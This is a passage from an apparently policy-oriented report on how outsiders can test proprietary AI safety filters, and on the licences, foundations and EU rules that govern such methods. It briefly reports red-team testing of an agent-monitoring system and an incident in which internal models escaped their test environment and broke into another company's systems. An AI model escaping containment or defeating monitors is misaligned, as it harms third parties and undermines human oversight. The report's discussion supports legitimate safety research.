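Terms of service often forbid what a tester needs to do. OpenAI's terms prohibit attempts to "discover the source code or underlying components" of its services, including its models. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, has found similar clauses on 282 platforms. It also reports that OpenAI's European terms make an exception for reverse engineering that the law permits. The social network X went further in January 2026. Its new terms ban "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Both are ways of getting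 past a model's safeguards, and nobody can find out how strong a safeguard is without trying to get past it.

VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* cites cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, for example, suspended the artist Reid Southen after he shared images he had made with its generator. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) endorsed their complaint that the threat of a ban discourages safety research. The suspensions show that the threat is real, but they don't show how many studies researchers abandoned because of it.

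The companies face a difficulty because a careful test can look like an attack. Suppose Tarn advertises that its filter lets through fewer than one dangerous request in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, a tester who sent n random dangerous requests would see no failures with probability 0.999ⁿ. That probability falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 requests, so the tester needs about that many in a row without a failure to support Tarn's claim with 95 per cent confidence. An account that sent 3,000 requests for poisons and explosives would probably trigger any sensible abuse-detection system, and Tarn might close it long before the test was finished.

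Owners can also restrict what testers publish. Outside evaluators with more access than ordinary customers usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public can rarely see what these contracts allow evaluators to examine or publish. If an evaluation contains no criticism, readers may not be able to tell whether the evaluator found nothing wrong or had to leave something out.

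Developers publish little that makes up for this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 of them on what they disclosed. Five said they gave outside researchers free credits to use their models. Only three, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked, and none gave outsiders what they needed to reproduce its safeguards.

### What each kind of access can support

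Testers need different access for different claims. The table applies this to Tarn's filter.

| Access | A finding it could support | What the tester still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the live service | The filter let through 4 of 3,000 test requests in March | Why those four got through, and whether Tarn has changed the filter since |
| Reference code | The running total resets when a user opens a new conversation | Whether the live service runs this code, and how well the weights score text |
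| Weights | A search through millions of rewordings found one that passes | Whether the live service uses these weights, and which attacks the search missed |
| Internal records | Tarn released the filter although it had failed one of the company's own tests | Whether Tarn left anything out of the records |

Source code alone is of limited use to a tester. Brundage and colleagues class it with training data, documents and logs as "outside-the-box" access, because none of these lets the tester observe the working system. Code and weights together are much more informative, since a tester can run the filter privately as often as necessary. Even then, the filter could fail more badly than it does in any test.

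A tester can also assess the filter correctly but misjudge the risk, because customers may get a different version from the one tested. Tarn might apply a looser limit for certain customers, or switch to a scoring model that uses less computing power when its servers are busy. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes substitute weaker models under heavy load without telling evaluators. They propose comparing statistical "signatures" of the tested model and the one customers get, a check that users of Perspective did not have.

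Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for whole companies, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the first, an auditor spends a few weeks querying a system, reads a limited set of private documents and mostly accepts what the company says. This can reveal glaring failures. The second takes months and adds staff interviews, samples of logs and the company's full safety documentation. The auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests, which could expose a developer that reported only its good results. The audit would still miss a determined fraud. The third involves years of continuous access to everything, including model weights, and should catch most concealment. The fourth is meant to work even if the company cheats at every opportunity, and would require surprise inspections and tamper-evident hardware.

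They roughly estimate that the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the other two several million a year. They recommended the first level for every leading developer and the second as an early goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they judged that the two highest levels were not yet feasible. An audit of one filter would presumably cost less than an audit of a company. But few university groups could pay for months of specialist work, and if the filter's owner pays, the auditor has a reason to please it. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for advising it, and missed one of the largest accounting frauds in American history.

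### Testing with the owner's permission

Many companies already invite outsiders to look for flaws, on terms that give the company considerable control. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes how OpenAI selects members of its testing network through applications, commissions the work and decides which researchers to assign. Some members contribute only five to ten hours a year.

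Anthropic's disclosure policy leaves more of the initiative to the researcher. It asks researchers to notify the company before they publish, though Anthropic says it supports their right to do so and wants only to coordinate the timing. It also asks them to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. That limit is reasonable for a website flaw, which one successful intrusion can prove. It doesn't suit a content filter, because the useful finding is a failure rate, which takes thousands of attempts to measure.

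In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But that policy may not cover research that involves no break-in, such as testing whether a chatbot can be persuaded to encourage self-harm. The policy also does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs companies' programmes for rewarding people who report flaws, introduced a "safe harbor", a standard promise that its customers can make to AI researchers (HackerOne 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, waive some restrictive terms, and support the researcher if someone else sues. The researcher chooses the tests. Copying an AI system to build a competing product may not count as good faith, which gives the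 company some protection.

Under HackerOne's model policy, the promise covers only research on the adopting company's own systems, which leaves a gap for patented methods. If Tarn adopted the policy, a researcher could attack Tarn's live service without fear of a lawsuit. The Ohio group, running its own copy of the filter on university computers, would not be testing Tarn's system and might get no protection.

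Adoption is voluntary, and the uptake of HackerOne's older promise for ordinary security research suggests that it will be slow. In May 2026, pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* found that 171 of the 590 programmes visible to its account, or 29 per cent, had adopted the older promise, which dates from 2022. pwnkit keeps the underlying data private, so nobody else can check the count. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises an earlier review of seven leading AI developers, which found that none protected outside research comprehensively.

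One objection to broad protection is that criminals would claim to be researchers, so Brundage and colleagues would make the protection conditional. Researchers would have to follow published rules, report flaws responsibly and avoid taking sensitive data, and they would have to show in any dispute that they had done so. In return, the company would neither sue them nor suspend their accounts. If an auditor approves a dangerous system and it causes harm, Brundage and colleagues also want at least one of the auditor and the developer to be liable.

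### Evaluators inside the company

Some evaluators now work inside the developers' offices, with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026 one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, investigating how internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

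The second visit shows that working on site does not guarantee good access. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Control over the final report is as important as access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed findings at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluator would keep editorial control and would tell readers if a deletion affected the conclusions. This is a good rule for any private test because it lets the owner protect trade secrets but not hide poor results.

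A small number of invited groups still can't replace open testing. The developer decides whom to admit, and an evaluator who hopes to be asked back may be tempted to soften criticism. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators, but a chief executive's promise is easier to withdraw than a contract.

### Open test software, hidden questions and vendors as inspectors

Anyone can run Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open test software, or Petri, which Anthropic released. Users choose which tests to run, and the software's licence doesn't stop them from publishing the results. Other developers can also read Petri's code to check whether it favours Anthropic's models. But a researcher who uses either tool to test a closed chatbot is still bound by that chatbot's terms.

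Test questions are harder to share, because a developer can train on them. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, therefore keeps some items in its AILuminate safety benchmark hidden. MLCommons decides what the benchmark contains, and critics can't rerun the hidden part to check a grade. These drawbacks are worth accepting for a test that developers can't study in advance, as long as the organisation holding the questions doesn't sell the products it grades.

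Test questions stay secret only if the company whose product is being tested doesn't record them. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluators' questions. Anthropic's outside evaluations use a setting that prevents the company from storing the questions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

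A newer technique runs the tester's questions on the owner's model inside a sealed part of a computer chip, where neither party can read the other's secrets. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute, though only on small systems that the public doesn't use. If it works for full-sized models, owners could no longer argue that outsiders need a copy of the weights to test them.

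Vendors can also become inspectors. Nvidia, which sells technology for self-driving cars, is accredited as an inspection body. Its engineers may know its products better than any outsider, and could find faults that others would miss. But a sceptic should give less weight to a favourable report from Nvidia on a car that uses its technology than to the same report from an independent laboratory.

### The fewest permissions that would make testing independent

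Tarn could keep its filter proprietary and still let outsiders test it properly. It would need to grant four permissions, but it would not have to give away the weights or let anyone deploy the filter for free.

1. A free patent licence to run the method for testing. It should be open to everyone, cover later versions of the method and be irrevocable, so that Tarn can't withdraw it after a bad result. This would protect the Ohio group, which neither American patent law nor HackerOne's promise does.
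2. Permission to attack the live service, with a promise not to sue the tester or close the account. Tarn could ask testers to register and prove who they are, which would help it distinguish them from criminals, but it should not be able to reject a qualified tester for being critical.
3. Enough queries to a fixed version of the filter to measure a failure rate, at no more than the ordinary price. Tarn should not keep the test questions or train on them. Testers should also be free to use ordinary customer accounts, to check that Tarn hasn't given them a better filter than everyone else gets.
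4. The right to publish all results after a fixed delay, perhaps 90 days. Tarn could use the time to correct factual errors and repair the filter. It could ask a tester to withhold the exact wording of an attack that still worked, but not the number of attacks that succeeded.

With these permissions, outsiders could measure how often the filter fails on the requests they try, but they could not explain every failure or check what Tarn's managers knew before a release. If Tarn wants people to believe a stronger claim, for example that it tests every new version before customers receive it, Tarn should open the relevant records to an auditor it did not choose.

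The second permission carries the most risk, since a patient criminal could register under a false name and practise getting past the filter. Identity checks would reduce that risk but not remove it, and Tarn might reasonably set stricter conditions for requests about weapons that could kill thousands of people. The other three permissions would have little downside for Tarn beyond losing the ability to hide a poor result. Tarn could grant all four without a new law by changing its own licence and terms of service.

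## Which licences and ownership arrangements keep a safety method open?

Tarn, the fictional filter company, could let outsiders test its method and still forbid them to deploy it. Opening the method for everyday use takes a stronger commitment, which should hold even if Tarn gets new managers or sells its patent. The table lists commitments roughly from weakest to strongest. The order in the middle is debatable, because a mutual licence gives members more than a FRAND promise does but gives outsiders nothing.

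| Commitment | Who gets protection | If the owner sells the patent | How protection can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive pledge (OpenAI) | Anyone who has not sued or harmed OpenAI or its users | Not stated | Not stated |
| FRAND promise (to the IETF) | Anyone who implements the adopted standard and agrees terms | The promise follows the patent, as far as the law allows | The owner can't revoke it |
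| Mutual licence (SAIL) | Paying members | Depends on the membership agreement | Depends on the membership agreement |
| Royalty-free policy (W3C) | Anyone who implements the standard | Existing licences generally continue | The owner may suspend it for users who sue |
| Public dedication | Everyone | The buyer gets nothing it can enforce | It can't |

### OpenAI's defensive pledge

In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI promises in one sentence to use its patents only defensively. The promise applies to parties that do not threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, start a proceeding, help others to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

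A company that makes a patent pledge normally wants an exception that lets it use its patents against anyone who sues it. OpenAI doesn't limit this exception to patent claims. Read literally, its pledge stops protecting a newspaper that sues OpenAI over copyright, along with anyone who helps the newspaper.

The exception for harm is a bigger problem for safety work because OpenAI doesn't define harm. OpenAI has good reason to exclude a criminal who defrauds its users, but a rival that wins customers with a better filter also harms it in a sense, as does a researcher who publishes an attack that works on ChatGPT. OpenAI probably wouldn't sue the rival or the researcher, but their lawyers would still want to know who decides what counts as harm.

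OpenAI also doesn't say how long the pledge lasts, whether the company can withdraw it, or whether a buyer of its patents would have to honour it. A developer who had relied on the pledge could argue in court that OpenAI must honour it, but that argument would be weaker against a buyer that had promised nothing. NIST's licences on the Kyber patents are much firmer on both withdrawal and sale.

### A FRAND promise for an AI safety architecture

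On August 31, 2026, Sangam Das, an independent inventor in India, offered the Internet Engineering Task Force fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms for a safety architecture. *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-openai-anthropic-extraction* (Das, 2026) concerns a design that Das calls "execution finality". Under this design, an AI system's decision has no outside effect, such as releasing a model's secrets, until a separate check confirms that the proper authority has approved it.

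The draft's title names OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is a submission by one inventor, Das, and not a standard. Das's disclosure lists six international applications and no granted patents. An applicant has to pursue such applications country by country to obtain patents, and Das lacks the money to do so everywhere.

Das promises to license, possibly for a fee, only the claims needed to implement a specification "actually adopted by the IETF". The promise excludes broader architectural concepts, alternative implementations and optional functions. Das may license these exclusively for particular fields or organisations. The promise covers nothing until the IETF adopts a specification, much like SawStop's offer to license its saw brake once a rule was in force.

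Excluding optional functions could matter a good deal for safety. Suppose the IETF adopted the design with a required approval check and an optional function that reverses harmful actions. A hospital that wanted the reversal function might need a separate licence, but Das could already have given one company exclusive rights to that function. The hospital could then use only the less safe form of the standard, unless a government ordered a compulsory licence.

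Nobody can yet say which claims will count as necessary, because one of the applications is about 8,598 pages long and applicants can change their claims during examination. Das isn't to blame for the basic arrangement, since standards bodies normally ask for promises on necessary claims only. Das also disclosed the applications with the first version of the draft, whereas the main dispute over Honeywell's terrain warning came after the rule was final.

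The promise is more durable than OpenAI's pledge because the IETF's rules make such declarations irrevocable and keep them attached to the patent after a sale, as far as the law allows. Das separately offers to consider free licences for governments' non-commercial uses, such as child safety and disaster management, but each would need its own written agreement.

### SAIL's licence among members

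Members of the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), which AI companies launched in April 2026, license their relevant patents to each other through a contract instead of a public promise. The Shared AI License Foundation (2026) named Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft as board members, eBay and TD Bank as board observers, and Block and Figma as other members. The founders want to spend less on lawsuits, especially those brought by firms that buy patents to enforce them.

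SAIL can't bind a firm that never joins. If a member sells a patent, the other members' main protection is any licence to it they already hold. A company considering joining should therefore check the membership agreement for what happens to its licences after a sale, and after either party leaves.

The licences cover foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) and the software that enables them, including training software. According to *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026), they exclude hardware, user applications, user interfaces and uses of a model built for one field.

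Neither list mentions safety, so whether SAIL covers a safety method depends on the method's place in the system. It probably covers a way of training a model to follow safety rules. A safety model for cars, such as Mobileye's RSS, seems to be a use in one field, so it probably isn't covered. Tarn's filter might count as software that enables the model or as part of the chatbot application around it. In a dispute, Tarn would presumably argue that the filter is part of the application.

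SAIL would also license fewer patents than its announcement suggests. According to the announcement, members have filed or acquired more than 33,000 patent families since 2019, but only some of these would be licensed. Scherer reports an analysis of LexisNexis data in which about 41.2 per cent of Anthropic's portfolio would qualify, making up 0.3 per cent of all the patents licensed. PatentVest counted about 17 families at Anthropic, so around seven would qualify, and the total for all members would be about 7 ÷ 0.003, or 2,300. The estimate is rough because the two firms may count differently. IBM would supply about 60 per cent of the total and Microsoft 32 per cent.

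Alphabet, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI had not joined when Scherer wrote, so the licences did not cover OpenAI's patent on removing personal information from text, or any patents Google may hold on SynthID.

CMS describes SAIL's licence as non-transferable and non-sublicensable, so a member can't extend it to a university that wants to check a shared method. The university would have to join SAIL and pay the annual fee. The Open Invention Network, on which SAIL is modelled, charged nothing and attracted thousands of members, who agreed not to use their patents against the Linux operating system and related software. The law firm Marks & Clerk expects SAIL to face questions about FRAND-like duties and about where the shared patents end and the private ones begin.

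### Royalty-free policies and public dedication

W3C's royalty-free patent policy for web standards protects implementers that never joined W3C, such as universities. Selling a patent should not end that protection, because in American law a buyer generally takes a patent subject to licences the seller has already granted.

A body that wrote AI safety standards could copy this policy. But Tarn could stay out of the working group, or join and exclude the one patent claim that everyone needs. If Tarn joined, the group would at least learn of the exclusion in time to choose another method.

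Dedicating a work to the public goes further, but the effect depends on which right the owner gives up. In January 2026 Anthropic released its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, under CC0. Authors use CC0, a legal tool from the non-profit Creative Commons, to give up their copyright as far as the law allows. OpenAI had done the same with its Model Spec in 2025. Any developer may copy Anthropic's text, rewrite it, sell it or train a model on it without giving credit. Neither Anthropic nor a company that bought it could withdraw that permission.

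However, CC0 expressly does not waive patent or trademark rights. Anthropic's release of its rules would not affect any patent on a way of training a model to follow them. The release also doesn't include the model weights or training data. A rival could already have written its own document with the same ideas, but now developers can use the exact wording, which makes it easier to compare how well different models follow the same rules.

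To free a patented method, the owner has to act on the patent itself. American law lets an owner dedicate the rest of a patent's term to the public, after which a buyer would have nothing to enforce. Rogaway did much the same for OCB when he stopped paying the fees on his patents. An inventor who hasn't filed yet can publish the method and never apply, as OpenAI did with RLHF. But a dedication covers only the patent it names, so Tarn could give up its patent on the original filter and keep another on the faster version that customers want.

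### Apache, MIT and custom licences

Whether developers may use a patented method in an open-source program depends on the code licence, but they often read "open source" as permission to use everything in the program.

Under Apache 2.0, the licence on Google's text watermark, contributors expressly license their patents as well as their code. The patent licence covers claims "necessarily infringed by their Contribution(s)", alone or combined with the work they contributed to. It is irrevocable, but users lose it if they sue someone for patent infringement over the same work.

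The patent licence that comes with a published program covers that program, not the method in general, so a developer who learns the method from the code and writes a new program from scratch may not be covered.

Keeping a safety tool's weights secret can also make the scope of its patent licence unclear. If Tarn published its filter code under Apache 2.0, the hospital in Ohio could add its own scoring model and run the filter. Tarn might then argue that the patent licence doesn't cover this use, because the published code can't score text without weights and so infringes nothing by itself, and the hospital's weights were never part of the licensed work. The hospital would have a good reply, since the code's only purpose is to run with a scoring model. Tarn could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence that licenses the patent for use with anyone's weights.

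The MIT licence, which covers Promptfoo, doesn't mention patents. A court might infer a patent licence from the permission to use the software, but a developer who relied on this would have to persuade the court.

Many safety filters do not have a standard open-source licence. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 filters for developers who work with open models. Only six had such a licence, four of them Apache 2.0 and two MIT. Eight came under Meta's Llama licence and three under Google's Gemma licence, and the other three barred commercial use.

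Such terms can still apply when another company builds on a filter. Nvidia built its Aegis filter on Meta's Llama Guard, so a customer who gets Aegis from Nvidia also has to comply with Meta's licence. Meta's limit on the number of users is particularly awkward for a shared standard, because it affects the largest chatbot makers.

WildGuard and MD-Judge were the most open filters in the comparison. Their makers published the weights, training data and documentation under Apache 2.0, so outsiders can retrain the filters as well as run them. Both handle only English, while Llama Guard 3 covers eight languages. A developer in Brazil might reasonably prefer Llama Guard 3 despite its less open licence.

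Newer licences try to treat a model as a package. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models. Nvidia agreed to use it for future versions of four model families. That August, reviewers in the Open Source Initiative's *For Approval* thread compared OpenMDW's rule on users who sue over patents with Apache's narrower rule.

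### Who pays and who votes in a neutral foundation?

A licence covers what people may do with existing code, but not who decides on the next version. Promptfoo's users were left with that uncertainty when OpenAI bought it. An owner can reduce the uncertainty by transferring the project to a foundation that no single company controls. The foundation usually takes over the project's name and code repository while the donor keeps its patents, so users still need a licence that covers those patents.

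The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 for software that AI agents share. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) lists its eight founding companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic gave the foundation the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools. The foundation had ten projects by October 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*). These are mostly tools for building agents, so the foundation is better evidence of how rivals share control than of how they share safety methods.

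Voting rights in the Agentic AI Foundation depend heavily on money. Its *Members* page lists eight Platinum places, all taken, at $350,000 each, with a guaranteed board seat and full voting rights. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect somebody to a shared seat. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $95,000, depending on their size and whether they belong to the Linux Foundation. Universities, non-profits and governments can join for free but have no vote.

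The Platinum members also control which projects the foundation accepts. Each has one representative on the committee that reviews proposals (Nalley, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, 2026). Observers can attend the committee's meetings, and lower-tier members can join the working groups, including one on security and privacy. By May 2026 the foundation had 190 member organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026).

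This arrangement protects the eight companies from one another. Nalley credits it with enabling OpenAI and Anthropic to create a joint standard for showing interactive content inside a chat, which both ChatGPT and Claude now support. Nalley chairs the foundation's board and works for Amazon, so this is not a neutral assessment. The arrangement gives much less protection to a university that thinks all eight companies have set a safety requirement too low.

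The Open Secure AI Alliance is closer to safety work. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that Nvidia launched the alliance in July 2026 to share tools for securing AI systems, and that it moved to the Linux Foundation in September. Members' contributions include Hugging Face's Safetensors format for storing model weights and a Microsoft system in which several AI agents look for software bugs together. The alliance has also proposed an exchange where companies would report AI incidents confidentially and turn repeated failures into shared tests and detection rules.

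OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent from the launch of the Open Secure AI Alliance, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the alliance because companies that run open models on their own machines need chips. The alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites companies, researchers and governments to join but does not explain who votes.

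ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) separates funding from voting power more clearly. It is a non-profit that gives away tools for finding and reporting child sexual abuse material and other harmful content. *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (ROOST, 2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and several charities among its founding partners. They and other donors had provided more than $27 million for its first four years.

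ROOST does not set a price for board seats. *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance* (François) lists seven directors, including Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and Mozilla's president Mark Surman. Only one, Vincent Courson of Google, was described as working for a founding partner. But ROOST will need new funding around 2029, and a donor can influence an organisation by declining to renew a grant.

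Foundations can also own the tests. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which will write public specifications and test criteria for AI systems. If a developer shows that its model meets the criteria, companies that build on the model can reuse the evidence instead of repeating the work. This would reduce the cost of switching between suppliers. However, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the first members, so companies will help write the criteria for judging their own products.

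### The case for exclusivity

Das gives the plainest argument for keeping some rights exclusive. An inventor without investors has to pay for filings and further research, and licence income could cover those costs. A company that spends its own money developing an unproven safety tool may also want a few years without competitors, as drug companies do.

This argument justifies charging for a safety method more easily than it justifies licensing it to only one company. If ten chatbot makers would each pay Tarn $250,000 a year, Tarn could earn $2.5 million a year and all ten would have the filter. A single buyer would have to offer more than that for exclusive rights, and its main reason to do so would be to keep the filter from its nine competitors. That is ordinary business for most inventions, but with a safety filter it leaves the users of nine chatbots with less protection. An exclusive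 licence is easier to defend when the tool is unfinished and only one company will pay to complete it. Even then, the licence could become non-exclusive after a few years.

Ownership also lets the inventor refuse dangerous customers. A government could use a content filter to censor its critics, and an offender could use an image detector to practise evading detection. Standard open-source licences don't allow the owner to exclude particular uses, which is one reason companies write their own terms. A patent is a poor tool for this, because the threat of a lawsuit deters honest companies but not criminals. Microsoft keeps offenders away from PhotoDNA mainly by vetting applicants and controlling copies.

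In favour of open source, François and colleagues argue that openness itself makes safety tools better. Their paper is the proceedings of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024, with more than 45 participants from universities, companies and civil society. Some closed filters return a verdict without a probability score, so outsiders can't calculate standard measures of their accuracy. Developers who run their own copy of a filter can also avoid unexpected updates like those that disrupted research based on Perspective. If more tools worked together, developers would waste less effort rebuilding the same protections.

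François and colleagues also draw on computer security, where defenders have long published tools that attackers could use. They quote officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who describe a general consensus that the benefits to defenders outweigh the harm, partly because attackers often get the tools anyway.

These arguments are persuasive for the harms the meeting concentrated on, mistakes by well-meaning developers and misuse by people with little skill, but the participants largely excluded highly capable attackers. The case for keeping the weights closed is much stronger for a filter meant to stop a trained biologist from getting help with a weapon, because such a person could study a private copy for months. That is a reason to restrict that filter's weights, but not to stop other developers from using the patented method with their own weights.

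## What can regulators do when one firm owns the method?

The licences, pledges and foundations described so far all depend on the owner's consent, but regulators can act without it. They can require a result and let companies find their own method, order the owner to license a patent, limit the owner's power to keep infringing products off the market, or require that the public can read the standard and its tests. The EU has taken the first approach with AI-generated content. American law has allowed compulsory licensing in two industries for decades, but agencies have hardly used it.

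### The EU's rule on marking AI content

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until December 2. As far as technically feasible, the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but the Act prescribes no technique. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

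The practical detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the European Commission published on June 10, 2026. Six independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 187 participants, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page of the same title. The experts, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, concluded in the Code that no single technique yet meets all four requirements. Companies that sign the Code therefore normally have to use both digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive. Plain text needs only the watermark because it can't carry metadata, and plain text shorter than 200 tokens needs neither. A company may use something else, even a single technique, if it can prove that the result is at least as good.

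The Code is narrower than a pure performance standard because it specifies two kinds of technique, metadata and watermarks, but its rules for providers don't name any company's marking method. For metadata, signatories have to follow established standards, which in practice probably means C2PA. There is no established standard for watermarks, so a company may design its own watermark or use a supplier's.

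The Code may still help SynthID indirectly. A developer that uses a supplier's watermark can rely on the supplier's test results but remains legally responsible for its own output. A small company would probably rather use Google's watermark and test results than pay to develop and test its own.

### Free detectors, with some exceptions

Signatories must also provide a free detector. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to anyone who sends very large numbers of requests, if the detector is expensive to run. But every signatory must give free and unlimited access to regulators, the police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, universities and civil society groups. Google has signed, so it must give these groups more access than its public website does, which limits daily use and bans bulk checks. Unlimited access is in some tension with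 rate limits, which Bontcheva and colleagues also recommend as a defence against attackers.

A company may restrict its detector for plain text to verified experts, because text watermarks are less reliable and a wrong result could mislead the public.

Two other provisions deal with problems that users of proprietary tools have already had. A signatory can retire a detector only if it supplies a replacement that works at least as well and still reads the old marks. If it stops supporting the detector without a replacement, for instance by going out of business, it has to make the detector available to the authorities. Users of the Perspective API have no such protection. Signatories must also supply results, on request, as a signed file with a timestamp and a fingerprint of the content. If Google changed its detector again, as it did after the Full Fact investigation, a politician with such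 a file could at least prove what the earlier version had reported.

### Connecting detectors without opening them

By February 2, 2027, signatories have to make their watermark detectors work together. Bontcheva and colleagues offer several ways to do this:

- Companies can give their detectors a common interface, so that a single service can pass a picture to each of them and interpret the answers.
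- They can add a "signpost", a second mark that anyone can read, which shows whose detector to use.
- They can build a joint detector, which any other signatory may join.
- They can use another arrangement that connects the detectors equally well.

Suppose a newspaper wants to check 1,000 pictures and 20 companies run detectors. With only a common interface, this might take 20,000 queries. If every picture had a signpost to the right detector, it would take 1,000. But a picture would have no signpost if it was never marked or if the signpost had been removed, so the newspaper might still want to try all 20 detectors on it.

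Like the standard for railway couplers, this arrangement standardizes only the parts that have to connect. Google can keep its networks and keys secret as long as other services can access its detector. This is a good compromise for image watermarks, but it doesn't let outsiders verify the detector's results. A signpost that anyone can read may also be easy to copy onto a genuine photograph. The Code requires safeguards against misuse but doesn't specify them.

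The Code's rules for providers also don't require signatories to disclose patents or promise licences. A company could build its own image watermark, meet every requirement of the Code and still face an infringement claim from another signatory.

### Who signed, and what "adequate" means

By November 18, 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, 219 had signed a separate section on labelling deepfakes and some published text, and 266 had signed at least one. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers that signed. Apple, ByteDance, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia were not on the providers' list, although all except ByteDance have adopted SynthID or agreed to. Not signing doesn't exempt a company from Article 50, which applies to providers based anywhere if they intend people in the EU to use the output.

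The Code has already had some effect outside Europe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, reported that Anthropic had signed it and begun watermarking Claude's output everywhere. A company that serves one model worldwide may find marking all output simpler than running a separate European version.

The Commission found the Code adequate on July 8, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), another law firm's note, explains that companies can therefore rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance throughout the EU. The finding is about the Code's text, and neither body tested SynthID or approved any watermark.

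Signing the Code also doesn't prove that a company complies. National authorities can still investigate what a signatory has done, and Faegre Drinker stresses that the Code is not a safe harbour. Companies that don't sign have to justify their methods case by case. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that they may receive more requests for information and may have to compare their measures with the Code's. This gives companies a strong reason to follow the voluntary Code, but not to buy any particular product.

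### Can a loose rule let in tools that don't work?

A rule that lets companies choose their method may allow methods that fail. The Code sets no maximum error rate, though it requires companies to test their watermarks against ordinary changes, such as cropping and screenshots, and against deliberate attacks. Until the authorities recognise common benchmarks, companies use their own, so each can choose how severe the changes are and which attacks to try. Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reports that experts warn technical gaps and the lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

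In DeepMind's published tests, SynthID's closest competitor did far worse against combinations of severe alterations than against single ones. A company with results like these could make its watermark appear fairly robust by reporting only the better figure.

A strict pass mark would solve that problem but favour one company's product. If the EU required 95 per cent detection after combined severe alterations, SynthID would be the only one of the eight watermarks in DeepMind's comparison to pass. Even without naming Google, the rule would push everyone towards Google's product, much as opponents of the table-saw rule feared it would push manufacturers towards SawStop. A pass mark of 55 per cent would also let in the closest competitor, but it would accept watermarks that go undetected almost half the time after such alterations.

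Regulators can reduce this conflict by requiring a common test before they set a demanding pass mark. Companies would then report comparable figures, buyers could see which watermarks were weak, and the authorities could raise the minimum as more companies improved. The Code allows for something like this, since the Commission's AI Office can endorse benchmarks after consulting the AI Board and a task force of signatories. Meanwhile, authorities can demand a signatory's test records and access to its marking and detection tools, though whether they find the weak ones will depend on how often they check.

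If only one company can meet the pass mark that safety requires, a government could keep the pass mark and make the company license its method. Lowering the pass mark is a poor answer.

### Compulsory licences for clean air

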